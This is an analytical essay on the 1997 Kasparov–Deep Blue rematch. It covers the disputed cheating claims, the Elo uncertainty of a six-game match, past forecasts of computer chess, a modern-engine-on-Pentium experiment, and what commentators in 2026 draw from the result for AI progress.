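Ken Thompson, who had co-created the chess machine Belle, watched the match as an outside observer. Kasparov complains that the machine crashed more than once during the match and that no observer could know what happened when the team restarted it. He also points out that there were two or three terminals in different buildings. These were real weaknesses, and IBM was at once the organiser, the sponsor and the opponent, so cheating was possible. But everything specific that Kasparov cited as evidence of cheating has an ordinary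 explanation, so he was probably wrong about game 2.

Humans helped Deep Blue between games, when the rules allowed the team to adjust its weights and opening book. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich suspected at the time that such changes explained the difference between games 1 and 2, and complained that they could never be sure which version of Deep Blue they would face next. The changes may well explain part of the difference, even if no human supplied moves during the games.

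### Games 4 to 6

Kasparov had chances to win the next two games. In game 4 he sacrificed a pawn for active pieces, ran short of time and missed a win. He considers this game the best of the match. In game 5 he again had the advantage, but Deep Blue ignored his advancing pawn, attacked his king and forced a draw by repetition. Analysts later found that he had missed a win there too. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked like a beaten man by then, even though the score was level. He regrets having agreed to a schedule with no rest day between games 5 and 6.

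In game 6 Kasparov chose the Caro–Kann, a solid defence that he rarely played. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, in his notes on the *1997 Rematch*, called the choice a great disappointment because it did not suit Kasparov's style. On move 7 Kasparov attacked a white knight with a pawn (7...h6), a known mistake. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn near Black's king (8.Nxe6), which left the king stuck in the centre and the pieces around it in each other's way. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and about an hour.

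Schaeffer and Plaat assumed that Kasparov had mixed up the order of two moves. Kasparov says he didn't believe a computer would ever capture on e6, which was a reasonable assumption about most programs. Doggers quotes the chess journalist Malcolm Pein, who recalled that Kasparov's team was convinced Deep Blue used the openings of ChessGenius, a commercial program. They sent Pein to buy a copy. Kasparov remembers that the knight retreated in that program.

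Deep Blue didn't have to judge the sacrifice, because the move was in its opening book, but when it was added is disputed. Illescas, one of the grandmasters on the IBM side, gave an interview to New In Chess in 2009. Cape Argus (2024) quotes his account of the instructions given to Deep Blue on the morning of the game in case Kasparov played 7...h6: "take on e6 and don't check the database. Just play don't think." According to Kasparov, Illescas also said that IBM had replaced the guard near Kasparov's rest room with one who understood Russian and could follow what Kasparov said to his assistant.

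Kasparov wrote to the magazine that these remarks nearly vindicated his doubts. According to a summary of the letter in *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009), he said he had lost both games with variations he had never played before, and that the team had somehow prepared for them both times. He made the same point to Doggers years later, asking why anyone would analyse that position unless they knew it was coming.

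The team had good reason to check the Caro–Kann on the morning of game 6, because game 4 had also begun with that opening's first move before turning into something else. Kasparov had played the white side of this variation himself, and the knight sacrifice, 8.Nxe6, was about ten years old. Hsu and Benjamin both say that the move had been in the opening book for weeks. When Doggers emailed Illescas about this, Illescas backed away from his own story and deferred to Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann". Their account also fits better with the team's statement that none of the lines they prepared specifically for Kasparov came up in the match.

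The story about the guard is more troubling because, if true, it means IBM was trying to eavesdrop on its opponent, which would be serious misconduct even if IBM learned nothing. But the story comes from Illescas, who was unreliable about the opening. There is no sign that anything the guard heard reached the machine.

Kasparov held to his suspicions for almost twenty years, until he wrote a book about the match. In a podcast in December 2016 he said that his research had raised his opinion of the Deep Blue team but lowered his opinion of the chess, both the machine's and his own. In the book, *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that he no longer thought Deep Blue had cheated, although he still thought IBM had behaved badly. Some of his doubts remained in 2024, when he told Doggers that he had "buried the hatchet" with IBM, but also that the company had never properly explained 37.Be4 and that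 its bugs somehow always worked in its favour.

### Why there was no third match

Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game match that autumn, with a rest day after every game, an independent organiser and all the money going to the winner. He also wanted the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. IBM declined, and Deep Blue never competed again.

Benjamin's explanation was that IBM had nothing to gain, was finished with chess and wanted the expensive hardware for other work. IBM had always presented chess as a test of parallel computing for uses such as drug discovery and financial modelling, and by that standard the test was over. IBM estimated that the match had brought it $500 million of free publicity, twice the figure for 1996, and its share price had risen by more than $10 to a record high. A third match could only put those gains at risk. Kasparov thinks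 that even a draw would have been a disaster for the company.

Hsu wanted to keep playing. He later left IBM and tried to arrange a new match with Kasparov using the chip design, but the match never took place.

According to Hsu's book, Deep Blue stayed in operation for several years after the match. This contradicts the many accounts in which IBM dismantled it immediately, which some of Kasparov's supporters treat as destruction of evidence. Benjamin also says that IBM dismantled the machine, but he gives no date, so his account is compatible with Hsu's. One of its two racks is now in the National Museum of American History in Washington, and the other is in the Computer History Museum in California. If Hsu is right, IBM did not hurry to get rid of the machine, but it could have run the disputed positions in front of witnesses for some time after the match and chose not to.

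## What has the win been taken to show about AI progress?

IBM never entered Deep Blue in another match, so the 1997 machine played only six games against a champion, winning two, drawing three and losing one. Kasparov (2017), in *Garry Kasparov*, an article for Fortune, called Deep Blue "conclusive proof that machines could surpass humans in complex cognitive tasks", but six games can't prove that much, even about chess.

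### Was Deep Blue stronger than Kasparov?

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, or 0.58 a game, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. But the results varied so much between games that this average has a standard error of about 0.15, which puts it only about half a standard error above the 0.5 expected of an equal player. A range of two standard errors either side runs from a machine 170 Elo points weaker than Kasparov to one 360 points stronger. The two would have had to play about 80 games for a 58-point lead to be two standard errors from equality. If Kasparov had found the draw he missed in game 2, with nothing else changed, the match would have ended 3–3.

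AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, has published two dates for when machines overtook humans at chess. *Historic trends in chess AI* gives 1997. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that Deep Blue's match win doesn't imply a higher rating than Kasparov's, and gives 2006. That year the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, passing Kasparov's peak of 2851, the highest rating any human had achieved by then. The later date is also approximate, because the Swedish ratings come from programs playing each other and are only loosely comparable with human ratings.

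*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It puts Deep Blue at level 4 of 5, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso"), which requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The later chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish are at level 5, "Superhuman", which requires outperforming every human. The paper calls these placings approximate, but Deep Blue's fits the match well, because a machine that can compete evenly with the world champion is easily in the top 1%, and the games don't show that it was better than everybody. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* rates Deep Blue higher, listing it among systems that "ostensibly outperform all humans" in one domain.

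### Who saw it coming?

The best-known early forecast came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a speech Simon gave in November 1957, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. It also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

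Simon's chess prediction took 40 years to come true, 30 years longer than he had said it would. In an email exchange the year after the match (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he still called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Given the delay, he can only have meant that they were right about the direction of progress.

Two leading AI researchers lost a bet because of this kind of optimism. At a conference party in Edinburgh in August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy of Stanford in a friendly game, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, a program running on a mainframe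 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). McCarthy and Michie had been too optimistic even about a player far below the world champion.

After that, people began to underestimate chess computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) write that when a reporter asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied, "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

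The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest. Kurzweil (2024), in *The virtual book revisited*, a reprint of a 1993 column, recalls that his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* predicted a computer champion by the end of the decade. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gives the predicted year as 1998. Unlike Simon, Kurzweil had ratings to extrapolate from. He put the leading machine at 2400 in 1990, against 2800 for the human champion, and by early 1993 a newer machine had reached 2600. A straight line through those ratings reaches 2800 in about 1996. But being right about chess doesn't make someone a good forecaster in general. In the same column, Kurzweil expected electronic books to make paper ones obsolete by the end of the decade.

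### Was Deep Blue a jump?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the top rating on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. Assuming a linear trend, the group found no year in which progress equaled ten or more years at the usual rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came when the testers introduced faster computers and a much stronger version of Rybka at about the same time.

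Deep Blue isn't in these data because the Swedish testers use standard hardware. The study shows that ordinary chess programs improved steadily, but Deep Blue could still have been far ahead of them. Deep Thought was about 350 rating points behind Kasparov in 1989, and Deep Blue was about 58 points ahead of him in 1997, judging by the match score. That is a gain of roughly 50 points a year. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020. On this rough comparison, Deep Blue looks like ordinary progress for a chess machine, although the match score is uncertain enough that the true rate could have been anywhere from about 20 to 90 points a year.

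Deep Blue was well ahead of any chess program on sale. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, rates the best programs for ordinary computers in 1996 at roughly 2300 and Deep Blue at 2700. At an improvement of 47 points a year, closing that 400-point gap would take eight or nine years. Deep Blue's lead came from IBM's use of custom chips and a supercomputer.

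### Hardware or method?

Kasparov has usually attributed the result to speed. In 2017, Fudzilla quoted him describing Deep Blue as a "$10 million alarm clock" that relied on "brute force, with little chess knowledge". According to Fortune (2018), he told an audience a year later that the aim was "making this damn thing faster and faster".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), made a broader version of this argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, outperform methods built on human knowledge. His first example was chess, where Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game.

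This is a poor description of what changed between the two matches, and "little chess knowledge" is wrong. The team spent most of the time between them on the evaluation function and its thousands of features, most of them weighted by hand. Search speed rose by at most a factor of 2.5, which added about half a ply of depth.

Sutton's account fits better over the whole project. Search speed rose from 50,000 positions a second with ChipTest in 1986 to 126 million with the 1997 machine. That is enough to search more than four plies deeper, a gain of nearly 900 rating points by the programmers' rule of thumb.

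Carlini, a computer scientist, investigated the question by running modern software on a computer from the time. It had a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor and 64 MB of memory, and would have cost four or five thousand dollars new. He used Crafty, a competitive chess program from 1996, and Stockfish, the strongest today.

| Program | Computer | Elo at 1 second a move | Elo at 10 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
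| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern desktop | 2614 ± 97 | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, tuned for the old processor | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

At 30 seconds a move, Stockfish reached a rating of 3180 ± 80. Carlini extrapolates to about 3300 for a tournament game, where Stockfish would have about six minutes a move, counting the opponent's thinking time. The extrapolation is uncertain because the gains were shrinking. Tripling the time added about 125 points between 1 and 10 seconds, but only about 70 between 10 and 30. The measured 3180 is still almost 400 points above Kasparov's rating. If the scale carries over to human opponents, Stockfish would score about nine points out of ten against him.

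Carlini credits better programming with 720 of the 1,335 points that chess programs have gained since 1996. In the one-second tests, modern methods add about 720 points to Crafty on the old computer, and a modern computer adds 615 to the old Crafty. The margins of error overlap, so it's safer to say that programming accounts for about half. Programming's advantage was clearer in a direct contest of 100 games, in which a modern program on the Pentium Pro won 78, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware.

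Even so, nobody in 1996 knew how to write a program that could beat Kasparov on a desktop computer. Stockfish also scores positions with a small neural network, and developers train such networks on enormous numbers of positions that strong programs have already scored. The old processor can run the network, but modern computers did the training, so some of what Carlini counts as programming came from modern hardware. It is unclear whether a team in 1996 could have done even a smaller version of that training, but they might not have needed it. Stockfish had no neural network until 2020, and by then it was already far stronger than any human, so an earlier version would probably also have beaten Kasparov on the Pentium Pro.

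None of this revives the case for hand-coded chess knowledge. The neural network replaces features that people used to write by hand, and many of the modern methods are ways of choosing which lines to search, such as looking less deeply at moves that seem unpromising. Deep Blue's designers mostly avoided such shortcuts as too risky. Sutton was right that search and learning would win in the end, but much of the gain came from searching more cleverly, which faster chips alone would not have provided.

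### A machine that could only play chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue was strong evidence against this guess, and later chess programs have disproved it.

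Researchers disagreed about what the machine had achieved. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote in The New York Times in May 1997 that denying Deep Blue really thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. McCarthy, who had lost the bet with Levy, was less impressed. In a 1997 book review for Science, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if scientists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced a little science but mostly very fast flies.

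McDermott and McCarthy can both be right. McDermott was asking whether Deep Blue's play counted as thinking, and McCarthy was asking how much researchers had learned about intelligence by building it. The machine's design supports McCarthy, since a table of values for rooks on files is useful only for chess.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky draw a lesson for AI safety from Deep Blue. They argue that if its programmers had specified a good move for every position, the machine could not have played better than they did. To build a stronger player, the programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves, though they could still predict that the moves would tend to lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the designers of a more general system would have a harder task because it would act in situations they had never considered.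 They would have to verify what the system was trying to do instead of checking how it behaved in each case.

The argument about individual moves is sound, but the confidence in the outcome needs qualifying. The team could expect Deep Blue to play well, but couldn't count on it beating Kasparov, and most experts expected it to lose. Chess also has rules that define a win exactly, so the team knew what the machine had to achieve.

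Deep Blue also shaped how researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, wanted to separate such hypothetical systems from existing ones like Deep Blue.

Today's general-purpose language models reverse Hofstadter's picture, since they can discuss poetry but play chess far worse than specialised programs. *AI in Chess* (2026), a compilation whose figures are best read as rough, gives the best language model a rating of about 1,750 in March 2026, compared with more than 3,700 for Stockfish. The lower rating is typical of a respectable club player, who could expect to score less than half a point in 100 games against a machine rated 2,700. Newer models may play better.

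However, a general model can be useful in chess without playing well. Carlini had Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 write the code for his experiment, including the changes to Stockfish. These language models might well lose to Deep Blue themselves, but they could adapt Stockfish, which would easily beat it.

### When people and computers played together

For some years after 1997, a person working with a computer could play better than either alone. In 1998 Kasparov started what he called advanced chess, in which each player used a program during the game. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at getting their programs to look deeper into the right positions. *AI in Chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion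 that a "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

This worked only while people could still see things that the programs missed. As the programs improved, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong. *AI in Chess* dates the end of the period to about 2014, though no single event marks it, and puts the gap between the best program and the best human at about 820 rating points by 2026. With that gap, the human would expect to score less than one point in 100 games against the program and would have little idea when to disagree with it. In MIT Technology Review (2022), Kasparov still called advanced chess a true model for many kinds of work with AI. If it is, the advantage of pairing people with AI in that work would also be temporary, since in chess it lasted only about fifteen years.

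### How people use the match in 2026

Kasparov himself draws an optimistic lesson from losing. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) writes that he was the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine. He wants democratic leaders to make the case for AI as American leaders once did for going to the Moon, and points to self-driving cars and cancer vaccines as early benefits. He takes job losses and misuse seriously but finds predictions of human extinction "light on specifics". He also warns that authoritarian states will keep developing AI if democracies stop. In ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, he attributes the danger to people, who "still have a monopoly on evil", and sees machines as amplifying it.

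His experience in chess doesn't support much of this. Kasparov did not lose his job in 1997. He remained world champion until 2000 and was still the top-rated player when he retired in 2005. Chess professionals kept their careers because the public wants to watch people compete, and a stronger machine doesn't change that. Translators lack this protection because their clients are paying for the translation. Deep Blue also provides little evidence about whether an AI system could become dangerous by itself, since it could only play chess. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a strong chess player, does worry about AI going rogue, according to ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026).

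Chess is better evidence that people will go on doing something they enjoy after machines surpass them. Kasparov said in 2022 that more people than ever were playing, even though their phones were stronger at chess than Deep Blue. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), the grandmaster Judit Polgar and Erno Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, similarly argue that solving a puzzle is still a pleasure when a robot can do it faster. They worry that people may give up the experience of thinking, failing and discovering things for themselves.

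In November 2026, when AI results in mathematics were drawing attention, Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, looked back at AlphaGo in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026). AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. It resembles current AI more closely than Deep Blue does because it learned to judge positions from games instead of relying on weights set by hand.

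Move 37 of game 2 was, by coincidence, the move that most unsettled both Kasparov against Deep Blue and Lee against AlphaGo. Kasparov suspected that a human had chosen Deep Blue's move, while Lee decided that AlphaGo was creative. A DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean largely agrees.
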